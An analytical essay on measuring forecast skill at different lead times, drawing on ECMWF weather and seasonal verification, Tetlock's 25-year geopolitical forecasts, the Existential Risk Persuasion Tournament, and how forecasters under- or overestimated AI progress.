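| Alarmist | 1.63 | 0.62 |

The alarmist wins only when the evaluator leaves out the quiet months.

For rare yes-or-no events such as earthquakes, MacKay describes a proper score that treats the two outcomes differently. A forecaster who states probability q receives 1 − q whether or not there is an earthquake, plus the natural logarithm of q if there is one, and higher scores are better. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten loses almost 0.1 points every time, including on every false alarm. If an earthquake happens, the logarithm subtracts 2.3 points instead of 13.8. The higher forecast therefore improves the forecaster's expected score only if they think an earthquake is likely enough.

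## How skill changes with lead time

A test measures skill only at the lead times of its questions, even if it has a good baseline, no leakage and thousands of questions. Weather centres can measure how skill changes as lead time grows, because they issue new forecasts every day and each forecast covers many days. By the time a given Sunday arrives, a centre has forecast that day's weather ten days ahead, nine days ahead and so on down to one. Centres average the scores of many such forecasts at each lead time and plot the averages as a skill curve.

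### Skill curves and the skill horizon

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) often measures progress in units of time, by fixing a level of skill and tracking the lead time at which its forecasts fall to that level. For rainfall probabilities, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) gives the level as a skill score of 0.10, which the forecasts drop to at about seven days. By this measure, AI weather models are about a third of a day ahead of ECMWF's physics-based model on large-scale pressure patterns. For rain, *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) puts the lead of ECMWF's own AI weather model at half a day to a day.

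Forecasts still have some skill at these levels. The lead time at which that skill runs out is called the skill horizon. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) measured it for 107 ECMWF forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each covering 32 days. Each forecast was an ensemble of 51 runs of one weather model from slightly different starting conditions, which together give a probability distribution. The reference was a set of 100 real weather sequences from the same time of year in the previous two decades. The paper placed the horizon where the ensemble's continuous ranked probability score stopped being significantly better than the reference's, using a strict 1% test.

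For local conditions at a single moment, the horizon was 16 to 23 days. It varied with the quantity, the region and the averaging period, as these figures for the air about 1.5 km up show (in days, excluding the tropics):

| | Single moment | Two-day average | Eight-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, northern hemisphere | 23 | 25 | more than 28 |
| Temperature, southern hemisphere | 16.5 | 18 | 25 |
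| West-east wind, northern hemisphere | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| West-east wind, southern hemisphere | 15.5 | 18 | 20 |

Across all the quantities and regions, each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon. Averages are easier to forecast because small timing errors matter less. If a storm forecast for Monday arrives on Tuesday, both daily forecasts are wrong, but the weekly rainfall total may be right.

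ECMWF's *SEAS5 user guide* (2017) gives a shorter limit of 10 to 15 days for daily weather, even with a perfect model. The estimates probably differ because Buizza and Leutbecher counted any advantage, however small, that they could detect on average over a large region.

Their definition also makes the horizon depend on the amount of data. When they used only 28 forecasts spread over the year, the horizon for northern pressure patterns fell from about 21 days to 18.5, because they could no longer detect the slight remaining advantage with so few forecasts. A test of AI forecasters with 40 two-year questions could produce a short horizon for the same reason, so evaluators should publish the skill at each lead time with its margin of error.

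Overconfidence can also make skill seem to disappear at too short a lead time. Suppose a forecast has a correlation of only 0.3 with the outcome at some long lead time. By the formulas for persistence and the mixture, stating that forecast at full strength gives 1.4 times the squared error of climatology, which shows no skill. Giving the same forecast a weight of 0.3 and climatology a weight of 0.7 lowers the error to 0.91 times that of climatology, which shows some skill.

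### Why seasonal forecasts can work

ECMWF forecasts seasonal conditions up to seven months ahead and El Niño up to 13 months ahead, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. These forecasts estimate how far the average over a month or season will depart from normal, not which days will be wet. Such forecasts are possible because the ocean, ice and parts of the land change much more slowly than the atmosphere and keep influencing the weather long after the details of today's weather no longer matter.

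Suppose a region's average summer temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1°C, and forecasters can predict this variation perfectly from the state of the ocean. Individual days vary around the summer's average with a standard deviation of 4°C, which nobody can predict months ahead. The predictable part then accounts for 1/(1 + 16), or 6%, of the variance of a single day's temperature, so a forecast for 14 July has almost no skill. In a 90-day average, most of the daily variation cancels out. If each day has a correlation of 0.67 with the next, the 90 days are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the daily variation adds only 16/18 = 0.89 to the variance. The predictable part then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.89), or 53%, of the variance of the 90-day average.

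Real seasonal forecasts do worse than this, and their skill depends heavily on place. Haiden and colleagues report that hindcasts for 1993 to 2016 generally had high skill in the tropics and mostly low or insignificant skill in Europe. Skill also varies from year to year. In the winter of 2024–25, there was no strong signal from the Pacific, and the temperature forecast missed the pattern over North America and the unusual warmth in Australia. The forecast for the following summer did fairly well in the northern hemisphere.

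Skill falls unevenly between the daily and seasonal ranges. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that ECMWF's index of unusually high temperatures has positive skill up to the fifth week, but its skill drops most between weeks 2 and 2.5.

The time of year can matter as much as lead time. Changes in the tropical Pacific between March and May are unusually hard to predict, so an El Niño forecast that spans those months is less certain than one issued in June. *How confident should we be in a prediction of El Niño?* (Stockdale, 2026) gives an example from spring 2017, when three forecasting systems indicated that an El Niño was fairly likely. By winter the Pacific had cooled into the opposite state, La Niña, which was outside the range predicted by any of the three. Elections probably have a similar effect on political forecasts. A three-month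 forecast of trade policy that spans an election may be harder than a nine-month one that starts just after it.

World events also have slow components, but these don't necessarily produce skill. A share index that grows by an average of 7% a year and moves by about 1% a day has a 51% chance of being higher tomorrow and about a 92% chance of being higher in ten years. The ten-year question is much easier to get right, but a forecast of 92% shows no skill because it is the base rate for ten-year periods.

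### Following the same event through time

An evaluator can draw a skill curve for an AI forecaster by choosing events with known settlement dates and having the system forecast each one 180, 90, 30 and 7 days before it settles. The outcomes are then the same at every lead time.

Each lead time also needs its own reference forecast. In the border crossing example, the best mixture of persistence and climatology scores 0.134 one month ahead and 0.210 six months ahead. An AI forecaster that scores 0.126 and 0.190 has a skill of 0.06 at one month and 0.09 at six, so its skill rises although its accuracy falls. If the evaluator keeps using the one-month mixture at six months, the reference puts far too much weight on the crossing's present status and scores 0.274, and the AI's skill appears to be 0.31.

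Even a suitable reference forecast can do poorly for a while, which makes the forecasts compared with it look more skilful. ECMWF's winter forecasts for weeks three and four have recently beaten persistence by a wide margin, which they had not done before. Haiden and colleagues point out that persistence did poorly in those winters, apparently because the northern hemisphere had no long spells of stationary weather.

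Comparing short questions with a different set of long ones doesn't give a skill curve. Suppose a forecaster's Brier scores are:

| | One month ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of share prices | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Survival of treaties | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The forecaster does worse at a lead time of a year on both topics. But if share prices make up 80% of the short test and 20% of the long one, the average score is 0.196 on the short test and 0.090 on the long one. A reader who saw only these averages would conclude that the forecaster is better at long range. If the proportions were reversed, the averages would greatly exaggerate the decline.

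Matching the events creates a different problem for AI forecasters, because a model's training data gets older between forecasts. If a model forecasts an event two years ahead and again one month ahead, its training data is 23 months older the second time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* cites two studies in which models' accuracy declined over time even when they could retrieve recent articles. This ageing worsens the forecasts made closest to the event, so the skill curve looks flatter than it would if the training data were equally recent for every forecast. Switching to a newer model partway through would make the curve look steeper.

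For ForecastBench's dataset questions, the system forecasts all of a question's resolution dates on one day, which avoids ageing. Each lead time is then scored on different outcomes, and some dates may be harder to forecast than others, so the evaluator needs to average over many starting dates.

Prophet Arena, the live test behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, schedules several forecasts before each event settles and compares them with the market price. At each forecast, every model receives the same search results and the latest prices. The study covers 72,136 yes-or-no markets from 1,367 events that had settled by 11 October 2025. It found that models absorbed new information more slowly than the market as settlement approached. They could have kept up by repeating the price in their prompts, so they evidently gave it too little weight.

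An AI forecaster's skill relative to a market can therefore be lowest at the shortest lead times, the opposite of the pattern in weather forecasts. For example, if the AI and the market both score 0.20 two months ahead, the AI's skill is zero. If they score 0.10 and 0.05 on the last day, the AI has become more accurate, but its skill has fallen to −1. Its skill was higher two months ahead because the market had less information then and was easier to match, not because the AI forecasts better at longer lead times.

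### A small monthly error over ten years

An AI system with a good short-range record may still forecast poorly on questions that take years to settle, because an error too small to notice in one-month forecasts can become large in a ten-year forecast.

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster always says 2%. This error adds (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001 to the forecaster's expected Brier score. On one-month questions, the forecaster's expected score is 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for someone who knows the true chance.

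If an event has a constant 1% chance of happening each month, the probability that it happens within n months is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A forecaster who believes the monthly chance is a constant 2% will forecast 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Period | True probability | Forecast | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 2% | 0.0001 |
| 1 year | 11% | 22% | 0.010 |
| 5 years | 45% | 70% | 0.062 |
| 10 years | 70% | 91% | 0.044 |
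| 30 years | 97% | 99.9% | 0.0007 |

The penalty is largest at just under six years, then shrinks because both probabilities approach 100%. At ten years, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

An evaluator can detect the error in one-month forecasts, but only with many questions. Showing that the forecaster scores worse than someone who says 1% takes about 3,100 independent questions, by the formula for paired tests. By counting events instead, the evaluator can show that 2% is too high with about 1,300 questions, since about 13 events will happen where the forecaster expected 26. Asking 1,300 monthly questions about a single country would take more than a century. If 100 countries had the same monthly chance and were independent, 13 months would be enough.

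Most short-range tests contain far fewer rare events than this, and questions with probabilities near 50% don't help, because a forecaster can be well calibrated between 20% and 80% and still be wrong by a factor of two at 1%.

### When the rate itself changes

If the monthly chance is 1% for two years and then rises to 3%, the ten-year probability is 1 − 0.99²⁴ × 0.97⁹⁶, or 96%. If the monthly chance instead falls to 0.2% after two years, the ten-year probability is 35%.

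| Monthly chance after two years | True ten-year probability | Penalty for saying 70% | Penalty for saying 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 70% | 0 | 0.044 |
| Rises to 3% | 96% | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Falls to 0.2% | 35% | 0.122 | 0.313 |

The forecaster who says 70% was exactly right about the monthly chance for two years. If the rate then rises, that forecaster still scores worse than the one who was wrong by a factor of two. No one could have learned this from one-month questions in the first two years, however many were asked.

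Short-range questions also can't show whether a forecaster predicts changes in the rate. Someone who notices each change a month after it happens will do nearly as well on one-month questions as someone who predicted it years in advance.

Uncertainty about future rates also changes the best ten-year forecast. If the monthly rate is equally likely to rise to 3% or fall to 0.2%, the correct forecast is the average of the two resulting probabilities, 96% and 35%, or about 65%. Averaging the rates first gives 1.6% a month, which compounds to 83%. This is wrong because it treats the average rate as certain. An AI forecaster that calculates a long-range probability from its best guess of the monthly rate will make this mistake, and its forecast will be too high.

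### Questions that settle early

Scoring only the questions that have already settled gives badly biased results for questions of the form "Will this happen by 2035?", because usually only a "yes" can be settled before the deadline.

Take 1,000 independent questions about whether an event will happen within ten years, each with a constant monthly chance of 1%. After two years, about 214 have settled, all as "yes". The two forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

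| Ten-year forecast | The 214 settled after two years | All 1,000 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| 91% | 0.008 | 0.254 |

The worse forecaster seems far better while the evaluator counts only settled questions. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, except that the cases are selected by outcome because some outcomes settle sooner, not because anyone chose them. The bias also depends on how a question is worded. "Will this treaty still be in force in 2035?" can settle early only as "no", which favours forecasters whose probabilities are too low.

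The bias can also distort a skill curve. If the evaluator sorts forecasts by the time until each question settled, a forecast on a ten-year question that settles after a month counts as a one-month forecast, and the answer is almost certainly "yes". Sorting by the time until the deadline avoids this because the deadline is known when the forecast is made. The choice matters little for football matches and elections, which settle on scheduled dates.

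Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking for several deadlines from the start. If the forecasters also give a two-year probability for each of the 1,000 questions, all 1,000 can be scored after two years, including those where the event hasn't happened. The accurate forecaster says 21% and the other says 38%, which gives the second forecaster an expected penalty of 0.029. About 180 independent questions would be enough to detect this. The result fairly measures two-year forecasts, but it supports the ten-year ones only if the rate stays constant.

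### When short-range skill would carry over

Skill at one lead time may carry over to others because many of the same processes operate at every lead time, an argument meteorologists know from seamless prediction. For an AI forecaster, this argument depends on several conditions.

Short-range skill carries over to longer lead times only if the knowledge behind it is still useful years later. A report that a minister plans to resign on Friday helps greatly with a forecast about this week but hardly at all with one about 2031. Knowledge of how long coalitions last, or how long power stations take to build, loses value more slowly, as knowledge of the ocean's state does in weather forecasting. Without search, the AIA Forecaster did worse in its live test than a constant forecast of 50%, so nearly all of its skill there came from recent information. To estimate how much skill could carry over,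 an evaluator could withhold the latest three months of news and measure how much remains.

Rates must also stay roughly constant, or the forecaster must be able to predict how they will change. This is hard for AI strategy questions, because the technology being forecast may itself change the rates. Weather models can partly cope with new conditions because they are based on physics, but Stockdale warns that ECMWF's El Niño forecasts for 2026 may be slightly less accurate than past performance suggests, because a warming climate may interact with the models' errors and make the usual corrections less reliable.

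Forecasts also have to be calibrated at the longer lead time, which in weather forecasting often requires a separate correction. Buizza and Leutbecher corrected the ensemble's bias separately for each place, season and lead time, using 500 hindcasts for every forecast date. This extended the skill horizon from 12.5 to 22 days for temperatures in the tropics, and from 6.5 to more than 28 days for eight-day averages. Five-year AI forecasts have no such set of hindcasts, and a correction fitted to one-month questions may shift them in the wrong direction.

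Long-range forecasts can also be overconfident in a way that only comparison with other systems reveals. In April 2026, the runs of ECMWF's seasonal model put September temperatures in a key part of the Pacific between 1.7°C and 3.3°C above normal. Across eight forecasting centres, the low end of the range was 0.2°C above normal. Comparing AI forecasters may be less informative because many share a language model.

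A forecaster's short-range and long-range answers must be consistent with each other. Suppose an AI gives an event a 2% chance of happening in the next month and a 40% chance in the next ten years. A constant rate that gives 40% over ten years is only about 0.4% a month, so either the AI expects the rate to fall sharply or its two forecasts are inconsistent. Its record on one-month questions supports the 2% but not the expected fall, which determines most of the ten-year answer.

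Finally, the long-range question needs an informative short-range counterpart. If a country has just decided to build its first nuclear power station and construction takes at least five years, the station has almost no chance of opening in any of the next 60 months. An AI could answer all 60 monthly questions about the opening almost perfectly without knowing anything about whether the station will be open in ten years. Questions about earlier steps would be more informative, such as whether the builders will have a licence within one year and will have begun pouring concrete within three.

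## What the records of long-range forecasts show

Long-range forecasts whose deadlines have passed are the most direct evidence of whether forecasting skill extends years ahead, but evaluators can score very few of them.

### Why most old forecasts are hard to score

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser searched for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead to learn how far a grantmaker could rely on such forecasts. He found little of value. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say what score would count as reliable. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1967 put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the two sources that could settle it disagreed, and one of them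 counted only people aged 15 and over.

Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, so if half of a forecaster's predictions came true, we can't tell whether the forecaster was 50% confident and perfectly calibrated or 90% confident and seriously overconfident. Most forecasting exercises left no way to work out what a simple baseline would have scored. Even for the best-known exercises, the people who ran or funded them apparently never went back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

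The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of expert political judgment avoided most of these problems, but its 25-year forecasts had not yet resolved when Muehlhauser wrote.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 once the outcomes were known. In 1988, 13 people judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The study counted people as specialists if they worked professionally on the topic. There were 4 nuclear specialists in 1988, and 11 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists in 1997.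 The rest were well-educated generalists.

Conditions were poor. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, which is too coarse for rare events. They chose 0% for 65% of their answers. The Brier scores were:

| | Share that happened | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
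| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column shows the score a forecaster would get by giving every question the frequency in the previous column as its probability. Nobody could have known that frequency in 1988 or 1997.

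Specialists clearly beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In Murphy's decomposition, the nuclear specialists' advantage came mainly from resolution, which across all lead times was 0.046, twice the generalists' 0.023. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated, with reliability terms of 0.002 and 0.003. The specialists also weren't simply predicting proliferation more often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 15 times out of 66, compared with 37 out of 83 for the generalists.

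One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think that answering a few questions might reproduce most of this judgment, such as whether a state has a weapons programme, whether it feels its survival is threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. The answers change slowly, and the engineering behind a bomb hardly changes. Knowledge about secession and border wars may not stay useful for as long.

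The study also found that accuracy fell faster for questions about borders, where specialists had no advantage, than for questions about nuclear weapons. The Brier score worsened by about 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that knowledge which helps at short range slows the decline at long range, but the comparison covers only two topics.

The decline looks different when measured as skill against the base rate. On borders, the rounded scores give a skill of 0.33 at five years, 0.36 at ten and 0.12 at 25, so most of the skill disappeared between ten and 25 years. The nuclear specialists' skill was about zero at five years, 0.67 at ten and 0.50 at 25. Their accuracy fell with lead time, yet they had far more skill at 25 years than at five. However, only one of the 42 five-year questions settled as yes, so the five-year figure is weak evidence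 of their skill, and an evaluator who had scored them after five years could not have known how well they would do over 25.

The evidence for the specialists' lead is also weaker than its p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. The test treats 126 combinations of country and period as independent, although each country appears at three lead times. If each country's three scores were perfectly correlated, there would be only 42 independent comparisons and the test statistic would fall from 4.5 to 2.6. The result would still be significant, but all the nuclear events came from three countries, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year.

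Many of the questions were arguably easy. Anyone who followed the news could rule out Sweden and Brazil, which is enough to beat a base rate that gives Sweden the same probability as Pakistan. This is the pooling problem again, so the comparison with generalists is more informative than the comparison with the base rate. The specialists kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the countries that tested weapons and others that monitoring agencies were watching in 1997, such as Iraq and Libya.

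The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Constant rate from their 10-year figure | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Generalists | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant rate from their 10-year figure | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The specialists' answers roughly fit a constant annual risk, whereas the generalists' answers rose far too little over longer periods to fit one. The comparison is approximate because these are group averages. The specialists have the better scores because nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022. If someone had done so by 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85. History ran only once, so we can't tell whether the risk was low or the world was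 lucky. The specialists' better scores also don't help us choose between the groups' forecasts for the rest of the century, because both gave almost the same probability for 2097.

### A tournament on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity over periods from a few years to the end of the century. One aim was to learn whether people who forecast well at short range hold particular views about long-range risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that settled first.

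Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst of these groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse. Individual participants were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

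The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. This rules out a strong link, but a weak one could easily have been missed because luck has a large effect on scores from only 38 questions. Suppose forecasting ability has a true correlation of 0.4 with a participant's estimate of extinction risk, and luck accounts for 70% of the variation in scores. The expected correlation between scores and estimates is then 0.4 × √0.3 = 0.22, which a test with 169 people would detect only about 80% of the time. Even a strong link would show only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, and those beliefs could be wrong.

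On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

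Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

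### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

Later forecasts have also often underestimated AI progress. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP, unrelated to the forecasting system of the same name), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

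In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the experts' median forecast for the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

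The panel also forecast the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

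The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median forecast was about 2054. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

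The low forecasts were close to the rate at which the prize problems had been solved. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 25 years, which is about a 4% chance of a solution each year. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed experts in August and September of that year. Their median probability that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help solve one, was 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. A constant 4% a year gives 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% or 20% by the end of 2030. The match may be a coincidence, since many panelists didn't mention the base rate, but those who gave low probabilities often did. The base rate was a poor guide because it came from a period when AI could not do such mathematics.

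The wording of the question may also have kept the forecasts low. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panelists argued that this made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible however capable AI became. A low probability can therefore reflect the waiting period rather than doubts about AI. Alexander doesn't quote the question behind the 5%, so its wording could have lowered that forecast too.

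### When forecasters were right or too optimistic

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a quite different picture. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, with a fixed list of questions about the end of the year. Most were early in their careers in AI and expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2040. Their median forecasts and the outcomes were:

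| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

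The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue. Many had expected it to keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. They also expected three times as much public concern as there was.

Some well-known forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they raised this to about 75% in July. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it projected $38 billion a year for the leading AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

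Choosing different forecasts can reverse the overall conclusion. The small website AI Forecast Ledger tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five that had been settled by September, four overestimated how quickly AI would advance, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

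### A failure of skill or a few linked surprises?

Alexander writes that forecasting techniques that work in every other field seem to fail for AI, but adds that some experts see no problem. General forecasting skill may fail in this field, or people may remember a handful of linked surprises because they happened.

Listing only the breakthroughs that happened makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look very inaccurate, which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma. Early settlement adds to this bias, because the panel's forecast of 33% by 2030 has already proved too low, while a forecast that was too high can't be shown to be so until 2030.

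The surprises are also linked. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends, so they were all too low once the faster trend continued. Ten independent outcomes that each have an even chance of exceeding a forecaster's median will all exceed it about once in 1,000 cases. They will all exceed it half the time if they depend on whether a single trend continues and that has even odds.

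But selection and linked outcomes don't fully explain these results. The organisers of the 2022 tournament chose their questions before anyone knew the answers. If the four AI results had been independent, a calibrated forecaster with the superforecasters' probabilities would have had about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all four. Links between the results could raise that chance to at most 2.3%, because all four can't be more likely than the Olympiad result alone. For the experts, the corresponding figures are about 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The institute singled out these four results, and the forecasts on other AI questions may have been better. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters of 2022 expected AI to progress too slowly.

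It is weaker evidence that general forecasting skill fails in this field, because the AI Digest's respondents predicted most of their benchmarks well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes successful forecasts of AI capabilities largely to "taking log-linear graphs seriously", which means continuing a trend of constant percentage growth even when the result sounds like science fiction. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another 18 months, while doubling the score each time gives 32%. Todd lists adding a fixed number of points as one of the mistakes behind the forecasts that were too low.

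The most plausible explanation is therefore that forecasters chose a poor reference forecast. Expecting little change and starting from historical frequencies usually works well for wars and elections, but produces forecasts that are too low when a quantity is doubling every few months. Forecasters can correct this. By spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts about METR's measure. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

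Extending a trend helps less in forecasting AI's effects on society. The AI Digest's respondents did worse on revenue and public concern than on benchmarks, although most forecasters in Todd's review correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Nardo points to a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose technical predictions were mostly right while its political and cultural ones were mostly wrong. Nardo expects politics and the economy to have a growing influence on how AI develops, so the best forecasters of AI capabilities may be much less skilled at the questions that matter most for AI strategy.

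### Data that would tell the explanations apart

An evaluator could take every question that a survey fixed in advance and count how many outcomes were above the forecasters' median. If the forecasts are unbiased, about half should be. Detecting a true share of 75% with 80% power takes about 29 independent outcomes. The expert panel already asks enough questions to produce that many, but a single jump in AI ability can determine most of a year's outcomes. Those outcomes would not be independent, so the evaluator would need several years of results.

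It would also help to have the same people forecast other fast-changing technologies, such as batteries and gene sequencing, at the same lead times. If their forecasts are less accurate than a simple trend there too, their problem is with exponential growth and has little to do with AI. The climate results are a reason not to assume that forecasters underestimate every technology.

Forecasts made since 2025 offer another test, because forecasters have now seen the faster trend and adjusted to it. If these forecasts miss in both directions, the earlier misses probably came from one surprise, but if they are still too low, something more persistent is wrong. More of the 2022 tournament's questions settle in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

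The same tests could show whether AI forecasters do any better, but nobody appears to have published a scored set of AI forecasts about AI progress. Alexander's 5% figure combines humans and AI systems. A hindcast on the AI Digest's 2025 questions would be easy to run but open to leakage. The AI Digest ran another survey for 2026. If a developer archived an AI forecaster's answers to those questions at the start of the year, an evaluator could compare them with the human answers once the outcomes are known.

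Such a test should check in particular whether the language model underestimates what the newest AI systems can already do, which may happen because its training data is months old. An evaluator could ask the model for the current record on each benchmark before asking for a forecast. If the forecasts are too low only when the record it gives is out of date, better search would probably fix the problem. If they are too low even when the record it gives is current, the fault lies in how the model extends the trend.

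## Checking forecasts whose outcomes are years away

Climate scientists publish projections for 2050 and 2100, and governments have to decide now how much to trust them. Scientists can partly check these projections by testing the model's shorter forecasts and by scoring old projections whose dates have passed. Researchers who study forecasts of world events have proposed several other ways to judge long-range forecasts before the outcomes are known, and most of these also work for an AI forecaster with no long-range record.

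### Adjusting climate projections with seasonal forecasts

Climate models and seasonal forecasting models simulate many of the same processes in the atmosphere and ocean. *Toward seamless prediction* (Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, 2008) proposed using this overlap to correct climate projections. If a region's seasonal forecasts are badly calibrated, the cause may be errors in how the shared processes are simulated, and the same errors would affect the region's long-range projection.

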